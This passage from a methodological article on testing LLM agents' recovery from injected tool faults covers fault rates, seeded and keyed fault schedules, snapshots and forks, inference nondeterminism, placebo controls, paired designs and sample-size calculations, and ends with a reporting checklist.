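The paper attributes these retries to the agent, but in its pseudocode the injector makes them. The injector therefore removes almost 90% of the faults by chance, without any decision by the model.

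| Calls in the run | Runs with a fault if 20% of calls fail | Runs with a fault if 2.1% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 19% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 47% |

Near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent can recover from errors. An agent that makes ten calls per task and fails every time an error reaches it would still have a robustness score of about 0.81. If it recovered half of the time, it would score about 0.90.

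The injector's built-in retries also remove faults that an ordinary retry library would miss. Truncated responses make up 5% of the injected faults. An ordinary library would not repeat a call that returned a valid-looking partial result, but this injector does, so a truncated response reaches the agent in only about one call in 950. To test how the agent itself handles faults at the advertised rate, the experimenter would have to remove the built-in retries or raise the initial rate.

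The mix of faults that fire can also differ from the mix configured. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* based its mix on failure reports from 1,774 open-source tool servers. The resulting settings made 91.3% of faults permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient, but only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired were intermittent or transient. A permanent fault fires on every later call that matches it, whereas an intermittent fault, as the researchers programmed it, fires at most 0.42 times on average before the injector replaces it. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about recovery from temporary faults, as the researchers acknowledge.

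Those failure reports are a better guide to what kinds of fault occur than to how often. They give the relative frequency of reported problems, not the share of tool calls that fail, and people are more likely to report a problem that persists. *ANI-Gamut* deliberately sets its fault rate above realistic levels, which is reasonable for comparing interfaces but not for predicting how often agents will fail in use.

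An experimenter should log the configured fault rate, every fault the injector fires and every error that appears in the model's input. A random seed cannot replace this log, because it makes the fault schedule repeatable only while the agent makes the same calls.

### Keeping the task possible

Raising the severity can make a recovery test impossible to pass, depending on the combination of task, fault and injection point. For example, if the change tool fails permanently before the reservation agent has moved the booking, the agent can't complete the task unless it has another way to move it. The same failure does no harm once the agent has moved the booking correctly.

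Test designers have to check whether each task is still solvable at each severity level. Kaynar and colleagues designed an alternative route into every task, and in AnTrap, people reviewed whether each task remained possible. If a test with silent faults is supposed to measure whether the agent notices a contradiction, the agent also needs access to counterevidence before it uses the false result.

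Checking that a task can still be solved is much easier with a fixed injection point than with random faults. With one fault at a known call, the experimenter can run a known solution against that fault. With random faults, if each of 30 calls can fail or succeed, there are more than a billion possible patterns, even with only one type of fault. Since checking them all in advance is impractical, the experimenter can record the pattern each run received and test afterwards whether a solution exists under the same faults.

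Limited resources can make a task impossible even when every tool eventually works. AgentCE-Bench limits how many queries an agent can make for each slot. If a rejected query counts towards the limit, enough rejections leave the agent without the information it needs. The same problem arises with step limits, booking deadlines and seats that sell out while the agent waits to retry.

Severe faults can make a run impossible to complete. If the average includes these runs, the success rate falls as severity rises, even if the agent's ability to recover has not changed. If 30% of runs at the highest severity are impossible, an agent that recovers in every possible run scores 70%, and one that recovers in half of them scores 35%. The experimenter cannot interpret either score without knowing how many runs could have succeeded.

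## Restoring the same moment with replay, snapshots and random seeds

Suppose an experimenter wants to inject a server error just before the reservation agent moves the booking, and then watch 50 continuations from that moment. The agent and the airline's systems have to return to the same point 50 times. Papers often call such an experiment reproducible, but the word can refer to four different things:

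| What stays the same | In the reservation run | A claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault schedule | The first call to the change tool fails in every run | Two agents faced the same faults |
| State at the injection | The transcript, the booking and the running programs are identical when the error arrives | A difference in results comes from the error, not from earlier work |
| Continuation | The agent takes exactly the same later steps | The error changed the course of this particular run |
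| Distribution of outcomes | The agent succeeds equally often in each large set of repeats | The error lowers the success rate by 20 points |

Two agents can face the same fault schedule after doing different work, and an agent restored to the same state can still act differently. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a model can repair another agent's failed run by changing one action. Canale and Soulis took three tasks that Qwen 3.8 Flash had failed in at least two of three attempts, restored each failed run to its first irreversible action, repeated that action and let the agent continue five times. The agent succeeded in 60%, 80% and 80% of the continuations on the three tasks.

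Most claims about recovery concern success rates, so testing them requires many continuations from the same state, but the continuations can differ. To test a claim about one particular run, the experimenter has to repeat that run without the error while keeping every other chance event the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that experimenters should measure and report the kind of agreement their claim needs, instead of assuming that a restored run behaves like the original.

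### Seeds and fault schedules

A random seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same stream of numbers. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) uses seeds to repeat faults in 6,800 tasks with simulated databases, document searches, files and calendars. Each task has a written fault plan. A fault can start at a named tool, at a numbered call, when the arguments match a pattern, or with a set probability, which uses the task's own seeded stream.

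Sigdel and Baral say every run can be replayed exactly under a fixed seed. This holds in their tests because the three agents were rule-based programs, which, unlike most language models, make the same calls every time.

A repeatable fault schedule can still be unfair, because the faults may make some tasks impossible. All three programs failed every task that included a rate-limit or authorisation fault, and the study doesn't report whether any agent could have completed those tasks.

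Probability triggers have a less obvious problem when an agent's calls share one stream. Suppose a call fails whenever its random number is below 0.10, and two agents work on the reservation with the same seed:

| Next number in the stream | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Looks up the booking | Looks up the booking |
| 0.31 | Searches for flights | Searches for flights |
| 0.04 | Moves the booking (fails) | Looks up the booking again (fails) |
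| 0.77 | Moves the booking again | Moves the booking |
| 0.55 | Sends the confirmation | Sends the confirmation |

Agent B made one extra lookup, which used up the random number that would have made its change fail. The lookup failed instead, and Agent B hardly needed it, whereas Agent A must handle a failed change. Every later fault in Agent B's run also shifts by one call.

The experimenter can avoid this by calculating a separate number for each call:

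u = H(seed, task, tool, j).

j counts the agent's calls to that tool, and H is a hash function. It turns its inputs into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. The call fails if u is below 0.10. The first call to the change tool now gets the same number for both agents, regardless of how many lookups each agent made first.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of keyed selection in ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. The key combines the task, the tool's name, the call slot, the place in the tool where the fault can occur, and a seed. People reviewed every task, but a language model wrote the fault code from a prompt containing this rule, so the schedule is reliable only if the code follows it.

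Tian and colleagues tested the effect of hints by running agents on the same fault schedule with and without them. On a sample of 200 tasks, telling agents what was wrong with the tools after a failed attempt raised the accuracy of five models by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points. Ten more rounds without a hint raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. Because the schedule was fixed, the larger gain is unlikely to come from happening to draw easier faults.

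The choice of key still matters. If j counts all calls in the run instead of calls to one tool, an extra lookup shifts the later faults again. Even if j counts calls per tool, the same fault can hit different bookings when two agents look up the same two bookings in a different order. Adding the arguments to the key fixes this, but then "14 May" and "May 14" would produce different faults.

### Replaying, copying and forking the environment

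An experimenter can bring the environment back to an earlier moment in three main ways:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Reset the environment and run the recorded actions again | Tools may behave differently the second time |
| Snapshot | Save a copy of the state and load it later | Anything missing from the copy is lost |
| Fork | Turn one saved state into several separate working copies | The copies may still share outside services |

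Canale and Soulis use re-execution. Their agents work in a simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, correct stock levels and write to customers. To restore the moment before step t, the software starts from the beginning and repeats recorded actions 1 to t − 1 without calling the model. It compares every observation with the recorded one, byte for byte, before it changes anything. The failed runs in the main test averaged 66 steps, and the longest had 152.

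This works because every tool in the simulation gives the same result for the same state and arguments. On a real airline website, a new timestamp or fare would make the check fail, and replaying a payment would charge the customer again. The check covers only what the tools returned, so in a less predictable environment it could miss a difference in a database row that the agent never read.

Restoring a snapshot avoids repeating the agent's earlier actions. *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) saved snapshots of coding agents working on 12 software repairs. Each snapshot is an archive of the project's files together with the agent's transcript and the facts it had discovered. Creating a snapshot took 4.38 seconds on average and restoring it took 9.69 seconds.

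These snapshots are small, about 14 megabytes on average, partly because they omit the version history, build folders, running processes, open tool sessions and the virtual environments that hold a project's software libraries. They would therefore not preserve a fault in any of these, such as a broken dependency or a stopped test database. They might be enough for an experiment on a wrong fee in a source file.

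Akewar and Ranjan stopped the agents with a simulated crash and measured how much time a snapshot saved. One snapshot saved 100 seconds per task compared with none. A second snapshot, taken one step later, saved no measurable additional time, although it preserved 41.8 seconds of work. The restored agent worked out the remaining steps afresh instead of repeating the original ones, so more finished work didn't reliably make it faster.

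*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also saves running processes. It waits for any tool call to finish, freezes the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run), and saves its files and memory together. It can then roll the sandbox back or fork it into several copies. After the first snapshot, it usually saves only what has changed. In replays of recorded runs, this approach added 1% to the completion time of system administration tasks and less than 3% to that of software build tasks. Full snapshots added 20% and 59%, respectively.

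State on outside services is harder to restore, because the sandbox doesn't contain it. Planarian sends the agent's requests to such services through a proxy, which prepares a compensating action for each change. The prototype does this for databases:

1. Before a change, the proxy saves the old values of the affected rows.
2. After the change, it records which rows the change touched.
3. On a rollback, it reverses the changes in the opposite order, restoring old values and deleting new rows.

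The proxy rejects any request that it cannot reverse in this way. The method also assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime.

Compensation restores one earlier state at a time, so it cannot give two forks separate versions of the same database. If one fork of the reservation agent moved the booking to 14 May and another moved it to 15 May, the later change would overwrite the earlier one. Planarian therefore blocks forks from using services that support only compensation. Giving each fork its own version requires a database that can create branches.

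Planarian, which was designed to help agents recover, leaves the agent's context in place after a rollback and adds a description of the restored state and earlier attempts. In a recovery test, that information could reveal the fault, so the experimenter has to withhold the description and restore the transcript as it stood at the snapshot.

None of these methods can undo changes outside the system. If the agent has emailed a confirmation for 15 May, restoring the database does not remove the message from the customer's inbox. It also does not bring back a seat that another passenger has since bought. An experimenter who wants to repeat such a run needs a simulated mail service, or one that holds messages until the experiment is over.

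### Identical snapshots that continue differently

A snapshot can look complete but omit something that affects the rest of the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this with 24 saved states from AgentCE-Bench, the set of grid-filling tasks described earlier, in which tool calls can fail at random. A script that knew the correct answers made every call, so no language model added randomness.

They restored each snapshot five times, using the same seed as the original run, and compared the pattern of failed calls and the final state. The table shows in how many of the 24 states the results differed.

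| Comparison | 5% of calls fail | 20% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two live runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by re-executing the recorded actions | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and restored copies | 9 | 20 |
| Live run and a restored copy, with the position in the random stream saved | 0 | 0 |

The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states but often differed from the run they were supposed to reproduce. The live run had already used some of its random numbers by the time of the snapshot. Each restored copy had the right seed but restarted the random number stream from the beginning, so different calls failed. All five copies restarted the same way, so comparing them with one another didn't reveal the error. Saving the stream's position with the snapshot removed every difference.

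Without a seed, the fault would have been easier to spot. In a separate experiment, unseeded copies differed from one another in 17 states at the lower failure rate and 22 at the higher rate.

Snapshots are usually checked by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the saved data. This check detected all 45 small edits that Pakhomov and Nijkamp made on purpose. But the hashes here were identical because a hash covers only what is in the snapshot, and the snapshot did not include the position in the random stream. A better check is to compare a restored run with the live run, or with one rebuilt from the recorded actions.

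The final grade didn't distinguish the conditions either, because the scripted program repeated each failed call until it succeeded. A language model might give up or invent an answer after an error, so a shifted fault could change its result, but the experiment didn't measure this.

Other parts of the software can hold hidden state too. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored database files in AppWorld, the program kept using the old databases in its memory and gave no error. They found the problem by comparing the restored state with the saved one, and after a fix all 25 restored copies matched. In AgentCE-Bench, the standard software also runs several tasks at once from one random stream, so the timing of one task can change which calls fail in another. Keyed selection would prevent both random-stream problems if the snapshot includes the count of calls to each tool.

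### Why a model's answers vary at temperature zero

A model's output can vary even when its environment is restored perfectly. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same input should in theory give the same output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the outputs of hosted models still vary at this setting.

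The variation starts with rounding, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order of addition can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model does a huge number of these additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is ranked higher, and all the text after it may change as well.

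Rounding would affect the results in the same way every time if the model always added the numbers in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises the laboratory's argument that the order often depends on other users. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the calculation. The result may be repeatable for a given batch, but the experimenter cannot control which other requests are in it.

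In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on the server changed the model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, or 2.5%. If each step of an agent run had an independent 2.5% chance of changing, about 53% of 30-step runs would change in at least one step.

A restored run can differ from the original even on an otherwise idle server. In the live run, the model wrote its earlier actions one token at a time. After a restore, it may read the same actions as one block of input. Xin and colleagues explain that this can group the additions differently. Servers also often store calculations for text they have already processed (prefix caching). *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how cached and uncached processing can differ when every request runs alone, so other users' requests cannot be the cause.

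### What batch-invariant inference changes

Batch-invariant inference calculates each request in the same way whatever else is in the batch, so other users' requests don't affect the result. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running models, offer it as an option. At temperatures above zero, repeating a run also requires a fixed seed for choosing tokens. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a seed for each request.

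The main drawback of making output repeatable is slower inference. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required repeatable output forced the whole batch through slower calculations and cut the server's throughput by 56%.

Newer methods let experimenters repeat a run of an open-weight model exactly, with much less slowdown than in 2025. Xin and colleagues kept many of the fast calculation routines and held constant only the choices between them that had depended on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to controlled sizes, which raised output by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant inference.

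To estimate a success rate, the experimenter has to change the model's seed between continuations while keeping the state and the fault the same. If the reservation agent runs 50 times with the same seed, state and calculations, it produces the same run 50 times, which counts as one observation.

Users of hosted models usually cannot choose how the server performs its calculations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a model hosted by another company, and none of four repeated calls gave the same output. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four calls are too few to estimate how often outputs match, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

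Only four of the 56 calls in the repeated runs could be compared with the first run. The agent soon left its original path, so the other 52 calls had no counterpart. Shah therefore recommends reporting how often the replayed model chooses the same action as before. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting.

The harness can replay the recorded actions up to the injection and call the model only for the actions after it, so the model doesn't have to reproduce its earlier output. This also works with hosted models, within the limits on edited histories explained earlier.

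### Recording the model version

A hosted model can also change between experiments. Canale and Soulis list this as a limitation of their benchmark, noting that open-weight models can stay fixed. If an experimenter runs the clean continuations in October and the faulted ones in November, an update in between could look like an effect of the fault, even if both sets start from the same restored state.

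For a hosted model, the record should include the provider, the exact model version (not just a general name such as "GPT-6"), the dates of the runs, and the reasoning and sampling settings. Some providers also return a fingerprint that identifies the server's configuration, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none in the responses they received.

For an open-weight model, the experimenter should record the weights, the serving software and its version, the numerical precision, and the type and number of GPUs. Xin and colleagues' guarantee covers changes in the batch only while all of these and the chosen calculation settings stay the same. Another laboratory could therefore run the same weights with the same seed on different GPUs and get a different continuation.

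## Control runs, repetition and fair comparison

Suppose the reservation agent receives a server error just before it moves the booking, and in 25 of 50 continuations the booking is still on 14 May at the end. This figure alone doesn't show whether the error did harm, because the agent might also fail half the time without it. To find out, the experimenter needs control runs that differ from the faulted runs only in the fault.

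### Three kinds of control

| Control | In the reservation run | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed run | The agent works with no injection software | The fault gets the blame for failures that would have happened anyway |
| Placebo run | The harness restores the same state and sends the call through the same wrapper, which returns the real result | The fault gets the blame for side effects of the wrapper or the restart |
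| Neutral edit | The experimenter adds a harmless message as long as the harmful one | The mistake gets the blame for the effect of extra text |

Each task needs more than one undisturbed run, because clean runs of the same task can end differently. In Kraishan's tests, two clean runs ended with the same database only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched a clean run 59.6% of the time, which is less than 4 points lower and could be chance. Without the comparison between clean runs, the loss would have looked like 40 points. The clean figure also ranged from 41.7% to 84.4% across models, so each model needs its own baseline.

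*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* includes a control for the injection software. Agents worked on each task with no proxy, with a pass-through proxy that changed nothing, and with a proxy that injected faults. The pass-through proxy changed each setup's average score by at most 0.55 points out of 10, whereas the faults lowered the average task-completion score by 4.85. None of the 18 tests of the pass-through proxy showed a significant effect. It may still have had one, but it was far too small to explain the drop in task completion.

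A control run needs a neutral edit only when the injection adds or rewrites text. The effect of a neutral edit is hard to predict. Irrelevant text broke the counter in Serval's experiment, but the neutral note barely changed recovery on AgentCE-Bench.

### The placebo in ReplayRCA

Restarting an agent can change the result even if nothing else changes. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed runs by teams of agents, with the model's temperature at zero. The original failure recurred in 67.97% of the reruns. Most of the others apparently failed in a different way, since full reruns turned at most 6.90% of the failures into successes within three attempts.

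In ReplayRCA, Canale and Soulis subtract what a restart achieves without help. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, then names one step t and one replacement action a′. The harness restores the state before step t, carries out a′ and lets the original agent continue five times. For the placebo, it restores the same state, repeats the agent's original action aₜ and again lets the agent continue five times. The score is

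causal repair = success rate after a′ − success rate after aₜ.

Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failed runs. The table shows three of these models and a baseline that repeated the agent's own action at a random step.

| Diagnoser | Success after the intervention | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | +51.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | +42.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | +36.1 |
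| Original action at a random step | 27.7% | −0.6 |

Without the placebo, changing nothing would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures. Accounting for the placebo also reverses the order of the two Claude models, because Fable more often chose steps from which the agent would have recovered anyway. The reversal could still be due to chance, since none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple tests. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, which raised Claude Haiku 5.5's score by 15.2 points in a separate test.

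The placebo can also show that an intervention did harm. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund, and all five continuations failed. Three of the five placebo continuations succeeded, so the intervention scored −60 points rather than zero.

The placebo has to be applied at the same step as the intervention, because its success rate varies by step. It succeeded 19% of the time in the first quarter of a run but never at the final step, where repeating the last action reproduces the failed result.

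In a second test, supervisors watched recorded runs without knowing the outcome and could replace one irreversible action. Canale and Soulis mixed 25 successful runs with the 62 failed ones. Without these controls, a supervisor that always intervened would have seemed good at spotting failures. GPT-6 Luna intervened in 8 of the 25 successful runs, and the other four supervisors intervened in 1 to 3. GPT-6.1 Sol was also better at diagnosing failures afterwards than at preventing them, scoring 45.2 points for causal repair when it read the whole failed run but 30.6 when it watched the same runs live.

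A recovery experiment can use the same design in reverse. Half of the reservation agent's continuations from one frozen state receive the server error, and the other half receive the real result through the same wrapper.

### Pairing each faulted run with a clean one

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured the effect of one wrong argument in a tool call by pairing each faulted run with a clean run of the same model on the same task with the same prompt. In the faulted run, the harness intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced a value with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London or a date 180 days away. The agent then saw the result of the altered call. A program checked the calls, the final state and the values in the answer.

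Seven models, all now old, produced 1,085 pairs:

| | Right with the wrong argument | Wrong with the wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the clean run | 230 | 286 |
| Wrong in the clean run | 47 | 522 |

The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5). Only the pairs whose two results differ contribute to this increase, which equals (286 − 47)/1,085. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, shows that chance alone almost certainly could not produce a split as uneven as 286 to 47.

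A wrong argument is unlikely to help an agent, so the 47 pairs in which the agent did better with one probably reflect chance variation between runs. Some of the 286 pairs in which it did worse must also reflect chance. We can't tell which, because each model ran each task only once per condition, but chance changes in opposite directions tend to cancel in the average.

The increase was 44.7 points in the 376 pairs where the faulted run executed at least one call and no call failed validation. Gurram treats this figure as descriptive because the agent's behaviour after the injection partly determined which pairs counted. The clean error rate in these pairs was only 26.3%, so they involve easier tasks or more capable models than the full set.

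A paired design also can't correct for a poor grader. When three language models judged the same pairs by majority vote, the increase was only 2.5 points. The models compared each answer with a reference text that described the task but did not contain the correct answer.

### Testing only the tasks an agent has solved

Many experiments inject a fault only into tasks that the agent has already solved without one. This can greatly exaggerate the damage.

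Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks without a fault and a 50% chance with one. In a single clean run of each task, it solves about 60. The experimenter repeats only those 60 with the fault, and the agent solves about 30. Success seems to have fallen from 100% to 50%, although the true fall is 10 points. The 100% is partly luck, because the experimenter used the same runs to select the tasks and to measure the baseline. In a fresh clean run of the 60 selected tasks, the agent would solve about 36, which gives the correct fall from 60% to 50%.

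Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the filter also changes which tasks the result describes. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard:

| Tasks | Clean success | Success with the fault | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Hard | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| All | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Solved once in a clean run | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |

Three quarters of the selected tasks are easy. Comparing faulted runs with fresh clean runs of these tasks correctly measures the fault's effect on them, a fall of 12.5 points, but not its effect on the full set. Rubey and colleagues made this kind of comparison possible by running each of their 218 tasks 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with one.

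There are still good reasons to filter. Experimenters can't measure an agent's recovery on a task it can never do, and faulted runs on such tasks waste money. A successful run also supplies a correct path into which the experimenter can insert the fault. The filter matters less if the experiment measures something other than lost success. For instance, He and colleagues required a clean success first but counted how often agents adopted a false fact. However, filtering tasks separately for each model gives the models different tasks, so a comparison between models should also cover the tasks that all of them passed.

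Selecting failures causes the opposite problem, because some runs fail through bad luck and the agent will succeed next time. Canale and Soulis therefore kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and then succeeded in at most one of five restarts. Of the 78 runs that met the first condition, 62 also met the second.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a fall from 60% to 50% with 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the experiment would detect a real fall of this size four times in five, and would report a difference one time in twenty if there were none. With independent runs, the number needed in each condition is

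n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385.

The 50 continuations in the opening example are therefore far too few to detect a fall of 10 points.

Pairing can reduce this number. If d is the share of pairs in which only one of the two runs succeeds, the number of pairs needed is

n = 7.84 × (d − 0.1²) / 0.1².

If every task is equally hard, d is 50% and the experiment still needs 385 pairs. With the easy and hard tasks above, the two runs of a task agree more often, so d falls to 35% and 267 pairs are enough. In Gurram's data, d was 31%.

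Repeating each task reduces the number of tasks needed, but only up to a point. With m clean and m faulted runs per task, the number of tasks is

T = 7.84 × (v + w/m) / 0.1².

Here v is the variance of the fault's effect between tasks, and w is the chance variance within a task, summed over one clean run and one faulted run. In the example, v is 0.0025 and w is 0.3375, so running each task five times per condition reduces the number of tasks needed from 267 to 55. Repetition doesn't reduce v, though. If the fault's effect varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, v would be 0.09, and the experiment would need at least 71 tasks however many times each was run.

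Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent makes results look too certain. Kraishan's agents noticed silent faults in 58.8% of 374 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 54% to 64%. But the runs came from 24 tasks, and Kraishan's published interval, calculated by resampling whole tasks, is 46% to 71%.

Adding tasks therefore often helps more than adding repeats. Canale and Soulis estimate that detecting a 10-point difference between two of their best models would take about 84 failed runs, more than the 62 they had. Using one continuation instead of five would have changed a model's score by only 3.2 points on average.

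The order of the runs also matters, because a hosted model can change during an experiment. Akewar and Ranjan randomised which branch of each pair ran first. They also decided in advance when to add a third repetition, which prevents experimenters from repeating a comparison until they get the answer they expect.

### Floors, ceilings and faults that never fire

Injecting faults can't much lower the success rate of an agent that almost always fails without them. Gemini 2.0 Flash was wrong in 94.9% of Gurram's clean runs and 95.4% of the faulted ones. It looked robust because it executed no tool call in 165 of its 175 faulted runs, so the harness rarely had an argument to alter.

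Very easy tasks cause a different problem. If two models both solve every clean task, the test can't show which is more capable. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, agents completed 95% to 100% of the runs with the idle proxy, and the researchers warn that their results may not carry over to harder tasks.

Dropping runs in which no fault fired can bias the comparison. In the study discussed earlier, the tasks behind those runs scored lower even without faults, at 7.61 against 8.15 for the others. Kraishan excluded such runs. Timeouts fired in 99% of trials but missing-tool faults in only 71%, so the results for the two faults come from different sets of trials.

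A placebo that records when the fault would have fired lets the experimenter compare only the runs that reach that point. For example, if the fault hits the first call to the change tool, the experimenter can compare runs that make this call with and without the fault. The comparison is fair because the two conditions are identical before the call. Selecting runs by what the agent does afterwards, as in Gurram's group of 376 pairs, is not justified in the same way, because the fault can change what the agent does.

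A step limit can also turn a slow recovery into a failure. Canale and Soulis set aside 31 first attempts that ran out of steps, and in 26 of them the agent had already completed the task but had not declared it finished. The experimenter should grade the final state of such runs and count them separately.

### Reporting checklist

- The success rate and number of runs for the undisturbed, placebo and faulted conditions, and for a neutral edit if the injection adds text
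- The rule for choosing tasks, with the results of clean runs made after the choice
- The number of tasks, the runs per task in each condition, and the order of the runs
- The difference in percentage points, with an interval that treats each task as a unit
- The number of runs in which the fault fired, and the result with and without the rest
- The step limit, the steps left after the injection, and the share of runs in each condition that reached the limit
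- Evidence that the task remained possible after the injection
- The model version, settings and dates
- Any rules for extra repeats or exclusions, and whether the experimenter set them in advance
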